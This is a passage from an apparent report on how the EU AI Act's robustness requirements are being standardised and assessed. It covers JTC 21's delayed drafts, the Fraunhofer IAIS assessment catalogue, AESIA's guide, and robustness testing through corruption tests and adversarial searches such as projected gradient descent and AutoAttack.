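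The cybersecurity draft, CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18282* (2026), has to cover all of Article 15(5), including adversarial examples, poisoned data and stolen information. Under the request, the committee must also take account of the Cyber Resilience Act. This draft is well ahead of the one on robustness, so a provider may be able to claim a presumption of conformity for deliberately altered inputs before any standard exists for accidental errors in the same inputs.

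JTC 21's programme includes considerably more documents than the table lists. Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from Luxembourg, reports 18 published documents and 35 in preparation as of July 2026. Those in preparation include standards on datasets, bias, conformity assessment and the evaluation of computer vision systems.

The international committee for AI standards, run jointly by ISO and IEC, has been faster. By July 2026 it had published 44 standards and was working on another 48, according to the same data sheet. One series concerns the robustness of neural networks. Part 2 (ISO/IEC, 2023) covers formal methods, and Part 3, issued as a draft, covers statistical methods. A provider can use these standards and describe the results in its technical file, but following the standards does not give a presumption of conformity.

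The Commission's request allows European standards to be based on international ones only where the international text is compatible with the purpose and approach of the AI Act. ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2024) reported that in 2024 JTC 21 declined to develop the standards on risk management and trustworthiness jointly with ISO and IEC, citing the specific European context. This gave the committee more freedom to follow the Act but also more text to write.

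### The late start on robustness

JTC 21 originally planned one trustworthiness framework for five of the ten subjects: logging, transparency, human oversight, accuracy and robustness. StandICT.eu's *Contribute robustness and accuracy requirements*, a call for experts to join the committee, still describes it this way. The committee then split the framework into Part 1, on logging, transparency and human oversight, and Part 2 (prEN 18229-2), on accuracy and robustness. DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework*, the German project entry, gives 15 May 2025 as the start of Part 2. The Serbian standards institute, ISS, recorded the end of an early comment period on 6 January 2026.

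By July 2026 the plan had changed. Logging, transparency and human oversight each had its own part, numbered 1 to 3, and the list from Luxembourg no longer contained a part on accuracy or robustness. On 4 August, DIN opened Part 4 on accuracy and Part 5 on robustness. Neither entry included a reason for the split, and neither listed a draft in late August.

JTC 21 does not publish its minutes, so the reason for the split has to be inferred from the dates. The three subjects from the old Part 1 reached enquiry, or came close to it, in 2026, when CEN and CENELEC were under pressure to deliver. The committee probably separated them so that those nearest completion could proceed without the others. The request also lists accuracy and robustness separately, but it already did so when the committee combined them.

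The renumbering can mislead readers. prEN 18229-2 is now a standard on transparency, as StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework* confirms, but one DIN entry puts the old title above an abstract about transparency. AESIA's *Robustness guideline*, a non-binding guide from the Spanish AI supervision agency, particularly emphasises prEN 18229-2 as the coming reference on accuracy and robustness. The agency offers the guide as practical help until harmonised standards exist, which may take some time for robustness.

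EN 18286 took just under a year from the start of its enquiry to its citation. If the robustness standard takes as long, its draft has to enter enquiry by about 18 December 2026 to be cited before the duties for credit scoring apply on 2 December 2027. For the heart monitor, whose duties start in August 2028, the deadline is in August 2027. A technically harder subject could well take longer, though a shorter procedure could save some months.

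The deadline for all ten subjects was 31 August 2025, ten weeks after the Commission adopted the request. Even the enquiry on EN 18286 began after that date. The request expires on 28 February 2027, and the Commission will probably have to extend or replace it again if it wants a harmonised standard on robustness.

### What a quality management standard can establish

The new standard EN 18286, which CEN-CENELEC introduces in *EN 18286 in the Spotlight*, changes rather little for robustness. It specifies how an organisation sets up, runs and maintains a quality management system. It corresponds mainly to Article 17 of the Act and applies to all sectors.

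Such a standard is a process standard, so an auditor who applies it examines the provider's procedures and looks for evidence that staff follow them. For the credit model, the auditor could establish that the provider has a written test plan, that a named manager approved the threshold before the test, and that the team repeats the test after every retraining. The approval record would also give the date of the threshold, which the technical file may lack.

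None of this establishes how the model behaves. Suppose two lenders follow the same procedure. The first allows small income errors to flip 0.5% of decisions, and the second allows 5%. Both set the threshold in advance, run the test, record the result and pass. The second lender's model may be ten times as sensitive to such errors, yet an auditor checking the process could find nothing wrong. The auditor might ask whether the lender gave reasons for the 5%, but a process standard provides no figure to compare it with.

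Conversely, a small company may prove that its model is stable but keep poor records of its design decisions. It would fail the audit even though the system performs well. The failure would still matter, because nobody could be confident that the next version would be as stable.

A provider that follows EN 18286 can rely on the presumption of conformity only for the quality management duties that the standard covers. It has to demonstrate the robustness required by Article 15 separately. The value of the standard also depends on who checks compliance. Credit scoring remains under internal control, so following the standard does not bring in an outside auditor.

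### Robustness of what, and to what

Even a standard on robustness may leave the provider to decide key questions. Tamponi and colleagues (2025) criticise horizontal standards, which apply to all sectors, for leaving open "robustness of what" and "robustness to what". They propose a layered approach that adds more specific requirements to the general ones.

The heart monitor's manufacturer could claim robustness for the network's classification of each heartbeat or for the alarm that the nurse hears. The network might misread three beats in a row without delaying the alarm, and a faulty connection might silence the loudspeaker even when every beat is classified correctly. The manufacturer also has to choose which disturbances to test, since a monitor that copes with electrical hum may still fail when the patient shivers. Two manufacturers could therefore both report a "robust" monitor after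 testing different functions against different disturbances.

The usual reply is that a single rule for all sectors cannot set numerical limits. A limit of 0.5% on flipped decisions might be reasonable for a consumer loan, but an alarm system would need different limits, such as how many seconds late an alarm may be or how many alarms may be missed. The Commission partly accepts this argument in its request. It acknowledges that a standard cannot always account for each intended purpose, and asks for at least a range of technical solutions from which the provider can choose.

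The request also says that the standards may contain "vertical specifications" for particular sectors. For accuracy, it calls for metrics and tools specific to certain systems where this is justified. It does not make the same demand for robustness, although the general permission for vertical specifications applies there too. The planned standard on evaluating computer vision systems is already more specific, but it covers a task rather than a sector.

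The reply about numbers is correct, but it does not fully answer the criticism. A horizontal standard could set no figures and still require each provider to state which output must remain correct, under what kind and size of disturbance, how often it may fail, and how certain the provider is of the result. For the credit model, the provider might state with 95% confidence that income errors of up to 10% change the lending decision for at most 0.5% of applicants. An examiner could check each part of that statement, and a customer could compare it with those of other providers.

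The general standard cannot settle whether 10% is the right size of error to test. That depends on how wrong recorded incomes usually are, which lenders and credit bureaus can find out but a committee covering all of AI cannot. A provider whose model fails at 10% has an incentive to test at 5%. A standard for credit scoring could prevent this by setting a minimum error to test, as the standard for toys sets the size of the cylinder. But somebody would have to write such a standard for each important use, and the general standard does not yet have a published draft.

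### The decision to speed up drafting

In mid-October 2025 the technical boards of CEN and CENELEC adopted exceptional measures to have the main standards available by the end of 2026. According to CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards*, a small group of experts already active in JTC 21 was to finish six of the most delayed drafts. The working groups would then receive the drafts for information and final comments. If the public enquiry on a draft was positive, the national bodies would skip the formal vote, and the committee would address comments from the enquiry in the next version.

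Both measures have drawbacks. A working group that receives a nearly finished text can correct it, but has less influence over its structure than one that writes it. This particularly affects trade unions and consumer groups, which can comment at the enquiry but not vote. Without the formal vote, a text may be published unchanged even after a national body points out a real defect. For most standards this would be a minor nuisance until the next edition, but under the AI Act the Commission could cite the first edition, and providers could rely on it, while the committee was still correcting it.

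CEN and CENELEC reply that the measures are temporary, that they consulted their institutional partners and the organisations representing groups such as consumers and workers, and that every draft still passes through the working groups and a full enquiry. The Commission also still assesses the standards, and can refuse to cite a defective one or restrict the citation. Delay also puts small companies at a disadvantage, because it is harder for them to argue from the general wording of Article 15 than for a large company with its own legal department.

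The acceleration has had little visible effect on the work on robustness. CEN and CENELEC wanted the main standards by the end of 2026, but the project for Part 5 began less than five months before then.

In October 2026 the Commission proposed a new regulation to change the whole standardisation system, making it faster and giving smaller companies more representation, according to EUbusiness' *EU to strengthen standards development to improve EU competitiveness* (2026). It would replace Regulation 1025/2012 (Adach, *Revision of Standardisation Regulation 1025/2012*, 2026).

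### Paid texts and closed meetings

Anyone can read the AI Act for free, but standards bodies sell the standards. The draft on human oversight, for example, costs at least €105.20 from DIN. At that price, the eight standards in the table would cost more than €800. This is a small sum for a company that develops a high-risk system. The objection to charging is stronger for everyone else, because an applicant who is refused a loan, or a researcher who wants to know whether a robustness test is any good, would have to pay to read rules that help decide whether the system is lawful.

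The Court of Justice ruled in March 2024, in a case brought by Public.Resource.Org and Right to Know, that there is an overriding public interest in disclosing harmonised standards. The Commission accordingly states in its request for AI standards that people may ask for the finished texts under the EU's rules on access to documents, which gives them a way to obtain a standard without buying it.

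The ruling does not settle access to the drafting process. In an April 2026 letter, *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, European Ombudsman Teresa Anjinho pointed out that the Court had taken no position on agendas, minutes or lists of participants. Projects in progress are confidential, and ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) refers readers who want details to their national standards body.

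Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns on lobbying, complained to the Ombudsman in July 2025, arguing that large technology companies dominate JTC 21 and that the public cannot see whom the experts represent. It wanted the Commission to publish the experts' affiliations and the minutes, as the Commission does for its own expert groups. The group had asked the Commission for such documents in May. In late August, the responsible department answered that it did not hold records of the affiliations and did not receive the minutes directly. The Commission told the Ombudsman that standardisation is a private activity based on consensus, and that the Commission may check the result against the law but not interfere in the technical content.

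On 25 November 2026 the European Ombudsman found no maladministration. It concluded in *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026) that the Commission had taken concrete steps to hold the standards bodies accountable and that its review before approval was meaningful. The Ombudsman still encouraged the Commission to press the standards bodies for more transparent procedures.

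## What assessment catalogues ask for and how they judge it

The standard on robustness has no published draft yet, so a provider that needs a method now has to look for one in the assessment catalogues. *Guideline for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (Poretschkin, Schmitz et al., 2023) presents the Fraunhofer IAIS catalogue, which gives developers a structure for their technical documentation and assessors one for examining it. The German original appeared in July 2021, three months after the Commission proposed the AI Act. Unlike the standards, the catalogue is free, and the institute offers companies advice on applying it, according to Fraunhofer IAIS's *AI Assessment Catalog*.

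### From protection needs to an overall judgement

The catalogue divides an AI application into two parts. The AI component is the trained model and the steps that prepare its inputs and process its outputs. The embedding is the ordinary software around it, such as the interface and any monitoring. In the heart monitor, the network that classifies heartbeats belongs to the AI component, and the software that sounds the alarm belongs to the embedding. The catalogue covers only risks specific to AI and leaves matters such as code quality to existing standards. It also assumes one AI component per application and does not address how several models interact.

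Six dimensions of trustworthiness, adapted from the 2019 ethics guidelines, contain 19 risk areas.

| Dimension | Main concern | Risk areas |
|---|---|---|
| Fairness | Unjustified disadvantage for individuals | 2 |
| Autonomy and control | Division of tasks between people and the application | 2 |
| Transparency | Whether users and experts can understand and reproduce results | 4 |
| Reliability | Quality of the AI component's outputs | 5 |
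| Safety and security | Harm from failures, and protection against manipulation | 3 |
| Data protection | Personal data and trade secrets | 3 |

For each dimension, the provider first rates the need for protection as low, medium or high, according to the damage a failure could cause. A low rating generally ends the examination of that dimension. Reliability can never be rated low, because if wrong outputs did no damage, a program that produced random outputs would do just as well. It is rated high if a wrong output can cause injury or major financial damage, and the catalogue's examples include pedestrian detection and automated lending decisions.

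If the rating is medium or high, the provider analyses the risks in each risk area and sets objectives, which describe when the remaining risk is acceptable. It then turns the objectives into criteria. Where possible, a criterion consists of a metric and a target interval, the range of values the provider considers good enough. The provider then documents its measures for the data, the AI component, the embedding and the operation of the system, and argues that they meet the criteria, which forms the overall assessment of the risk area. A summary for each dimension follows, and finally a judgement across all six, which also considers conflicts between them, for example that publishing more about a model can make it easier to attack.

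Every item has a code, so an assessor can trace a test result back to the criterion it is meant to satisfy. RE-R-RO-CR-02, for instance, is the second criterion in the robustness risk area of the reliability dimension. The catalogue also specifies whether a measure needs documentation, a test report, a process description or some combination of these. The reliability chapter contains 11 criteria and 31 measures, 13 of which require a test report.

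### A credit model in the reliability chapter

The chapter sorts inputs by how far they depart from normal operation. The application domain consists of the inputs that the provider expects during use and that the application should process correctly. The application boundary is the edge of this domain, the level of disturbance up to which the outputs should still be correct. The system should detect and intercept inputs beyond this boundary. Suppose the provider of the credit-scoring model follows this chapter, starting from a high protection need.

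For normal operation, the provider describes the domain, for example salaried applicants for consumer loans who have a credit bureau record. It also chooses metrics and justifies them. Poretschkin and colleagues recommend using as many metrics as possible so that developers do not optimise the model for a single number. The provider must also show that its data cover the domain. The simplest way is to divide the range of possible inputs into a grid and check that every cell contains data. This works for the toy model with two inputs. With ten inputs, each divided into ten intervals, the grid has ten billion cells, and 10,000 past applications fill at most one in a million. The catalogue then allows a reasoned argument in words instead, which is much harder to check.

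The provider also has to explain where the data come from and how it knows that the labels, the answers treated as correct in training, are right. Here the label is whether an applicant repaid, which the bank does not know for anyone it refused. The provider then searches for weaknesses in the model. In the catalogue's example, developers found that an image classifier recognised ships mainly by the wave pattern on the water, so they retrained it on images with more varied waves. Finally, the provider tests the model on data not used in training, and then again inside the bank's software.

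For robustness, the provider lists the disturbances it expects and estimates how often each occurs, how strong it is and what damage it could do. Each disturbance within the boundary gets its own target interval. The test data must differ enough from any disturbed data used in training. For example, an image classifier trained on pictures rotated by 90 degrees may still fail at 45 degrees, and a credit model trained on incomes that are exactly 10% too high may fail at 7%. The provider must also look for rare but difficult cases that a random sample would probably miss.

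This risk area includes adversarial examples, whether or not anyone designed them as an attack, because they reveal weaknesses in the model. The safety and security chapter covers measures that keep attackers away from the system, such as encryption and query limits. The AI Act places adversarial examples under cybersecurity, so the provider has to sort its results again for the technical file.

The system needs a detector for inputs outside the domain and a way to respond to them. For example, if the model is not meant for self-employed people, the software could recognise their applications and pass them to a loan officer. The provider specifies how reliably and how quickly the detector must work. The catalogue describes an extrapolation test for unfamiliar inputs that cannot be listed in advance. The provider removes one distinct group from the data, such as people paid by commission,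 and retrains the model. The provider then checks whether the detector flags members of that group as unfamiliar.

The next risk area concerns the model's estimates of its own uncertainty. According to the catalogue, neural networks often report high confidence even when they are plainly wrong. If the model gives 1,000 applicants a 95% chance of repaying and only 900 repay, the estimate is five percentage points too high. A common metric, the expected calibration error, averages such gaps over groups of applicants with similar estimates. An average can hide a large error for one group, so the provider may specify groups to examine separately. The provider may omit uncertainty estimates if it can justify this in detail.

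The last risk area covers changes after the assessment. The model may deteriorate as it learns from new data, or the conditions it operates in may change, as in a recession. The provider decides how often to retest the model and which results would trigger a new evaluation.

An assessor might then receive a file with entries like these, in which all the figures are invented:

| Risk area | Criterion set by the provider | Evidence |
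|---|---|---|
| Normal operation | Model ranks a random repayer above a random defaulter at least 80% of the time | 83% |
| Robustness, wrong income | Errors of up to 10% change at most 0.5% of decisions | 0.2% |
| Robustness, missed payment entered twice | At most 1% of decisions change | 4% |
| Inputs outside the domain | Detector flags at least 95% of self-employed applicants | 96% |
| Uncertainty | Calibration error of at most 2 percentage points | 1.4 points |
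| Changes over time | Retest every three months | Written procedure |

The model does not meet its target for missed payments that were entered twice. The provider must record this deviation, but the application does not automatically fail. The catalogue lists input checks among the measures for operation, so the provider could add a program that removes duplicate entries before they reach the model and then repeat the test on the whole application. If the provider leaves the 4% as it is, it must classify the remaining risk as negligible, non-negligible but acceptable, or unacceptable, and give reasons. At the end of the assessment, an assessor may accept a gap if it is within reasonable limits and the provider plausibly shows that a conflict with another dimension makes it unavoidable.

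The safety and security chapter would matter more for the heart monitor than for the credit model. It requires a planned response to every type of failure the system is supposed to intercept. A fault-tolerant response keeps basic functions running through a brief failure, while a fail-safe response puts the system into the least harmful state. A robot vacuum cleaner can switch off, but a heart monitor that did so would leave the patient unwatched, so it would have to call a nurse. If a fail-safe response could itself cause damage, the provider must show that it considered alternatives and chose the least harmful one.

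### Where a proof would fit

Neither the reliability chapter nor the safety and security chapter mentions formal verification. The word "formalized" appears often, but it means expressing a domain or boundary precisely, for example as the share of a pedestrian that is hidden from view. The catalogue cites an online tutorial by Zico Kolter and Aleksander Madry that explains provable robustness, but only in a footnote on training with adversarial examples.

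Exhaustive testing is the closest the reliability chapter comes to a proof. For a machine that sorts apples, the chapter suggests testing every combination of colour, variety and size under real conditions. With five colours, four varieties and three sizes, 60 tests would cover every combination, but not every apple or every camera image of one.

A provider could still include a proof, because the catalogue allows measures it does not list. The robustness criterion calls for "mathematical-statistical metrics", and the share of past applications with a successful proof could serve as one. The application boundary would also help with a proof, since a verifier needs the permitted disturbances in numbers. However, the overall robustness assessment has to refer to the test reports, so a proof could supplement the tests but not replace them.

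### Applications built on foundation models

The catalogue was written when developers usually trained a model for one task. Many now start from a foundation model, a large model trained on broad data that they can adapt to many tasks. *Developing trustworthy AI applications with foundation models* (Mock, Schmidt and colleagues, 2024) transfers the catalogue's method to applications built on such models.

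Assessment catalogues assess the application, because the requirements depend on its purpose and not on the technology behind it. They compare this to ordinary programming, where a team that uses code generated by a foundation model should still test its software. For example, if a bank used a language model to read applicants' incomes from their payslips, it would have to test how often the application extracts the right figure from its own customers' payslips, including blurred scans.

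The foundation model itself is harder to assess. For conventional AI, Mock and colleagues recommend defining an operational design domain, a concept borrowed from the car industry that describes the conditions under which a system is designed to work. Testers can use this description to search systematically for weak points. Mock and colleagues consider it practically impossible to write one for a foundation model, because the model's possible inputs and uses are too varied. Developers therefore compare foundation models using benchmarks, which are standard sets of tasks. A benchmark on reading documents could help the bank choose a model, but it would not measure how well the finished application handles the bank's own payslips.

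The adapted method has six steps. The developer defines the task and domain, analyses the risks and chooses metrics, selects a foundation model, selects data, builds and tests the application, and monitors it in use. The main addition is selecting a foundation model. Foundation models can also generate test data, although a bank would need to check that generated payslips resemble real ones.

Mock and colleagues doubt that suppliers of foundation models will demonstrate that their products are trustworthy unless regulators or customers press them to. They consider the applications a more urgent problem, because developers can build them so quickly that they may neglect quality assurance.

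### Questionnaires, audit criteria and quality labels

Other catalogues are less specific about robustness. ALTAI, which the EU's High-Level Expert Group published in July 2020, is the final version of the assessment list from the ethics guidelines. It is a self-assessment questionnaire that covers all seven principles. Developers state whether they have taken measures against faults and attacks, but the list contains no target values or pass mark. It is useful for finding neglected topics early in a project.

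AIC4, published in February 2021 by Germany's Federal Office for Information Security (BSI), contains criteria for auditing AI services in the cloud. It extends the BSI's existing cloud security criteria and covers robustness, performance, reliability, data quality, explainability and bias. Poretschkin and colleagues object that AIC4 neither specifies the requirements for these AI risks nor explains how to assess whether a particular system meets them. Their own catalogue gives much more guidance on both, but it also leaves the provider to set the actual values.

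capAI, a procedure that researchers at Oxford and Bologna published in 2022, is designed for conformity assessment under the AI Act. It follows a system from design to retirement and produces an internal review protocol, a summary for the EU database of high-risk systems and a scorecard that the provider can show to customers.

In 2020, the AI Ethics Impact Group instead proposed grades modelled on the energy labels of household appliances. An assessor breaks down each value, such as reliability, into criteria, indicators and measurable quantities, and derives a grade from them. The German engineering association VDE developed this approach further in its specification VDE SPEC 90012. Customers can read such a label easily, but they could not learn from a single grade that the credit model copes with wrong incomes and fails on duplicate entries.

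A newer German scheme is the voluntary quality standard from MISSION KI, an initiative of the Federal Ministry for Digital and Transport. VDE helped develop the standard and now offers assessments under it, according to VDE's *AI and Quality* (2026), which does not report how many applications have been assessed. The topics include reliability, data quality, AI-specific cybersecurity, non-discrimination and human oversight. For robustness, VDE expects an application either to produce meaningful results despite disturbances or to stop in a controlled way and inform the user. The standard is intended for low-risk applications, which exclude the credit model and the heart monitor.

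### The Spanish guide and formal methods

The Spanish guide on robustness, AESIA's *Companies developing compliance with requirements* (2025), gives formal methods a clearer role. The guide, which came out of Spain's regulatory sandbox pilot, states that statistical analysis can demonstrate a system's ability to keep its performance under all circumstances, but that "to test it requires some form of formal analysis". "Test" probably translates the Spanish *probar*, which can also mean "prove". The guide refers here to the ISO/IEC standard on formal methods for neural networks.

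AESIA distinguishes between local and global robustness. A local property concerns inputs near a particular example. For instance, the system must still classify a picture of a car as a car when the picture is rotated by 5 degrees. A global property holds for every valid input. Global properties are harder to specify, especially when single inputs, such as pixels, have no meaning of their own. AESIA considers both equally important for high-risk systems and wants providers to verify both, as far as the state of the art for the type of model allows.

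The guide's assessment procedure has six steps: set objectives and metrics, plan experiments, run them, analyse the results, interpret them and decide. The experiments may be statistical, formal, empirical or a combination. One of the two running examples is a system that detects false reports, for which the worst error is to dismiss a true one. The provider selects equal numbers of true and false reports, randomly replaces 5% of the words in each with words from a general Spanish vocabulary, and measures how the system's output changes. This test is easy to repeat, but people who write reports rarely insert random words. They make spelling mistakes and use synonyms, and a system could pass the test and still react badly to such variations.

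The other example is a system that recommends employees for promotion. Its provider concludes that it cannot develop a suitable formal method and combines statistical and empirical methods instead. This may well be the usual outcome, but the example does not show how a provider should decide whether a formal method is suitable.

Until the result meets the robustness goal, the provider goes back to an earlier step and repeats the procedure. It may add objectives or metrics, change the experiments or correct the analysis. The guide also lets the provider choose some threshold values during development. This is compatible with Article 9 of the AI Act only if the provider fixes these values before the final test and runs that test on fresh data.

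### From legal duties to 66 checks

Buscemi and colleagues, from research institutes in Luxembourg (LIST) and Sweden (RISE), start from the Act instead of a list of risks. They divide their eleven headings into 48 specific requirements and assign 66 checks to these. They classify 53 of the checks as controls and only 13 as tests. Five of the tests fall under the robustness and safety heading, which therefore relies more on observed behaviour than any other.

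They tried out the mapping on a system at the Swedish vehicle manufacturer Scania that detects cyberattacks on a vehicle's internal network. The system learns to distinguish normal network traffic from suspicious activity and alerts engineers. The table shows the seven robustness checks and the corresponding entries in the case study.

| Check | Type | Entry for the Scania system |
|---|---|---|
| M2.1 Stress testing | Test | Baseline models evaluated under heavy simulated traffic |
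| M2.2 Drift detection | Test | Monitor changes in traffic, for example after firmware updates |
| M2.3 Chaos engineering (deliberately causing faults) | Test | None |
| M2.4 Fail-over architecture | Control | Ensure that simpler rules or human monitoring take over if the model fails |
| M2.5 Red teaming (attempted attacks) | Test | Tested with artificial attacks, including manipulated clock signals |
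| M2.6 Human fallback | Control | Low-confidence detections go to a person |
| M2.7 Model calibration | Test | Performance metrics have confidence intervals; thresholds are adjustable |

The case study shows that engineers can apply the mapping to a real system, but it is weak evidence about the system's robustness. The entries for M2.2 and M2.4 read as instructions, not as reports of finished work. The entry for M2.7 does not match the check, which is for whether the model's confidence agrees with how often it is right. A confidence interval around a detection rate shows instead how precisely the engineers have measured that rate. The case study gives no detection rates, thresholds or other measured results, so a reader cannot judge whether the system passed any of the tests.

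Buscemi and colleagues define controls as process-based and tests as empirical, so a mathematical proof fits neither type of check. Formal methods enter the mapping only through citations of the ISO/IEC standard on formal methods in the entries on risk analysis, risk control and performance evidence. None of these entries requires a proof. Calibration is the only one of the seven robustness checks that the mapping assigns to the model itself. The others concern data, processes or the final product.

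### Thresholds and the assessor's judgement

All these schemes leave the numerical limits for robustness largely to the provider. Poretschkin and colleagues do this deliberately because, as with horizontal standards, no single figure would suit every application. They also show that someone other than the provider can set limits when the task is specific enough. The German standardisation roadmap discusses a 0 to 100 score for how closely a machine translation matches a human one, and recommends at least 35 for social media posts and 45 for medical letters. The catalogue contains no comparable figures for credit scoring.

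The provider must at least justify its limits, and an assessor can reject a weak justification. But like Article 9, the reliability chapter sets no confidence level or minimum sample size, so assessors may differ on whether to ask how many applications the provider tested.

Two assessors could also disagree about the same complete file. The catalogue distinguishes medium from major financial damage without giving amounts, and it notes that its examples may belong in a different category depending on the circumstances. One assessor might rate the wrongful refusal of a €2,000 loan as a medium harm and accept the result that 4% of decisions change when a missed payment appears twice. Another might rate the harm as major and reject the same result. The codes and written reasons would help them find where they differ, but the catalogue has no rule for settling the disagreement.

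A trial could measure how often this happens by having several assessors independently assess the same application. In the catalogue's foreword, a former minister of the state that supported the work promises "reproducible and standardized assessment procedures" and reports successful first pilot assessments with companies. Neither the foreword nor the chapters on method give the results of these pilots or compare different assessors' judgements.

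None of these schemes gives a presumption of conformity, but a provider can use a completed catalogue in its technical documentation to describe the solutions it adopted. Both the catalogue and Annex IV of the Act require the provider to justify its metrics.

Poretschkin and colleagues point out that an assessment provides more assurance if independent experts run their own tests instead of relying on the developer's. A notified body can do this for the heart monitor, but the credit model needs no outside examiner before sale.

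## Evidence from testing and statistical sampling

A provider or independent expert who tests an AI system first has to choose the inputs, and the result applies only to inputs of that kind. Researchers mainly use four sources: data held back from training, copies of those data with simulated faults, data recorded under changed conditions, and adversarial examples found by a search program. Simulated faults and changed conditions test corruption robustness, as *A Survey of Neural Network Robustness Assessment in Image Recognition* (Wang, Ai and colleagues, 2024) calls it, while adversarial examples test adversarial robustness.

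### Held-out data and simulated faults

In the basic test, the provider sets aside part of its data before training and later counts the model's errors on that part. This measures performance under the conditions in which the provider collected the data, and a model with a high score can still have severe weaknesses. *AgroVisNet* (2026) describes a network that recognises crop diseases in photographs. The network classified 99.57% of the held-out photographs correctly, but when the researchers brightened the same photographs, accuracy fell to 90.21% at the mildest of five levels and to 23.85% at the strongest.

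The second experiment is a corruption test. The tester applies a simulated fault to the held-out inputs at several strengths and records the accuracy at each. Gaussian noise adds a small random number to every pixel, motion blur imitates a moving camera, and weather effects add artificial fog or snow. *Benchmarking Instance-Dependent Label Noise with Controlled Corruptions* (2026) describes similar tests for tabular data. For the credit model, a tester could delete entries, replace gross income with net income or enter missed payments twice.

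The result of a robustness test depends on the range of corruption strengths it covers. In *Concept Bottleneck Models in the Wild* (2026), one image classifier's accuracy fell from 59% at the mildest level of Gaussian noise to 8% at the strongest. Accuracy can also drop abruptly. The crop-disease network stayed above 95% through four levels of image compression and then fell to 67.81% at the fifth, so a test that stopped at the fourth level would have missed the problem.

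Testers cannot reliably judge by eye which image faults will most reduce a model's accuracy. *VLM-RobustBench* (Saxena, Suglia and Minervini, 2026) tested models that answer questions about pictures, using 49 kinds of fault in 133 settings. Mild glass blur, which shuffles neighbouring pixels, lowered accuracy by an average of 8.1 percentage points across nine models. Strong darkening looks much worse to a person but lowered accuracy by only 1.6 points. The worst faults, which included resizing and elastic distortion, lowered it by up to 34 points. Averages across settings can hide large losses. One model lost more than a tenth of its accuracy in 13 of the 133 settings, although most mild faults hardly affected it.

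The simulated faults also have to suit the use. For heart recordings, ISO/IEC's draft standard on statistical methods, 24029-3, suggests simulating noise from power lines. The manufacturer of the heart monitor can simulate this noise fairly easily, but it would need recordings of real patients to know whether its simulated shivering is realistic.

### Data from changed conditions

Real recordings avoid unrealistic simulation, but they rarely isolate a single change. Mahin, Das and colleagues (2026), in *How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?*, trained five object detectors on 12,424 street images from clear days, then tested them without retraining in fog, rain and snow and at night. They scored each detector by average precision, which falls when the detector misses objects or raises false alarms. At night, the score for detecting people was 35% to 49% lower than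 on clear days.

Part of that drop may not be due to darkness, because the bad-weather images came from a different dataset. Differences in cameras, streets or labelling could also lower the score. The draft standard requires the main difference between two such datasets to be the condition under test. Mahin and colleagues could have checked for these other effects by also testing the detectors on clear-day images from the second dataset.

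In their results for fog, the overall score hardly changed, although the score for people fell by 9% to 13%. The overall score gives equal weight to cars, buses, trucks and people, so buses made up a quarter of it even though the fog images contained only 23. All five detectors did better on buses in fog than on clear days, which helped to hide the decline for people. An examiner who reads such a result should ask for the number of examples in each group.

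Good confidence estimates do not make up for missed objects. Three of the detectors kept a calibration error below 0.03 in all conditions, even though their overall scores fell by more than half at night. The calibration error compares confidence with correctness only for objects that the detector reports, so it leaves out any pedestrian the detector misses.

### Searching for adversarial examples

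Corruption tests apply the same kind of fault to every input, whereas an adversarial attack searches for the change to a particular input that most increases the network's error. The usual method, projected gradient descent, guides this search with the network's gradients.

The toy credit model can serve as an example. An applicant with an income of €23,000 and one missed payment has a score of 0.3, so the bank lends. Suppose the tester allows the recorded income to be wrong by up to 20%, which means anything from €18,400 to €27,600. The attack then works as follows:

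1. It starts at the recorded income and calculates the score, 0.3.
2. It calculates the gradient, which gives the change in the score for a small change in each input. Here, each additional €10,000 of income raises the score by 1.
3. It moves the income by a fixed step in the direction that lowers the score. With a step of €2,000, the income becomes €21,000 and the score 0.1.
4. If the step leads outside the permitted range, the attack returns to the nearest permitted value.
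5. It repeats these steps until the decision changes or it reaches a limit on the number of steps. Here, the second step leads to €19,000 and a score of 0, so the bank refuses.

If the tester had allowed an error of only 10%, the fourth step would have held the income at €20,700. At that income the score is 0.07, and the bank still lends.

In an image or a heart signal, the attack changes thousands of input values at once, each in its most damaging direction. Each change can be too small to notice, but their effects on the output add up.

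An attack can also fail to find an adversarial example that exists. Suppose the bank refuses an applicant with an income of €35,000 and two missed payments, whose score is −2, and that applicants may state up to twice their real income. Any stated income above €60,000 would produce a positive score and a loan. But at €35,000 the first unit of the network is at 0, so small changes in income do not affect the score. Because the gradient is zero, the search never moves, and the tester might conclude that the model is robust to overstated incomes. A search that started at €45,000 would have found an income that gets the loan within a few steps.

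Researchers call this effect gradient masking, and it can let a defence pass a weak test. In 2020, Croce and Hein combined four attacks into a standard package, AutoAttack, and applied it to more than 50 defended models. *Auto-ART* (2026) reports that the published robustness figures were often more than 10 percentage points too high. According to *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026), the package contains a search for the smallest harmful change, two versions of projected gradient descent, and Square Attack. Square Attack makes random changes without using gradients, so a flat region like the one in the credit model does not stop it in the same way. The paper also cites a checklist for testers, which includes designing attacks for the specific defence and checking that each search has run long enough.

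Newer models still lose much of their accuracy under AutoAttack. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compiles results for 186 defended models published up to 2024. Most results concern CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten classes. The most robust model there classified 93.6% of the normal pictures correctly, but only 75.28% when the attacks could change each colour value by up to 8 of 255 steps. Averaged over all 98 models in this comparison, accuracy fell from 87.49% to 53.44%. On normal pictures, these models were on average 7.6 percentage points less accurate than undefended models of the same or a similar design. A provider that adds such a defence may therefore improve one of the qualities Article 15 requires while reducing another.

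Even these figures are upper limits on robustness. If an attack changes a classification, the input is vulnerable, but if it fails, a better attack might still succeed. Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026) point out in *Adversarial Frontiers* that a good score may result from a strong defence or merely from a weak attack. They built new combinations of attacks that matched or outperformed AutoAttack on most of the 13 defences they held back for testing.

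The ranking of models also depends on the size of change the tester permits. When Scionis and colleagues varied this size, 17 defences for CIFAR-10 moved by at least five places in the ranking under one way of measuring changes. They recommend reporting accuracy across a range of sizes. This would also help examiners of the credit model, since a provider that reports accuracy for only one size of income error may have picked the size at which its model does best.

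### What a clean test run proves

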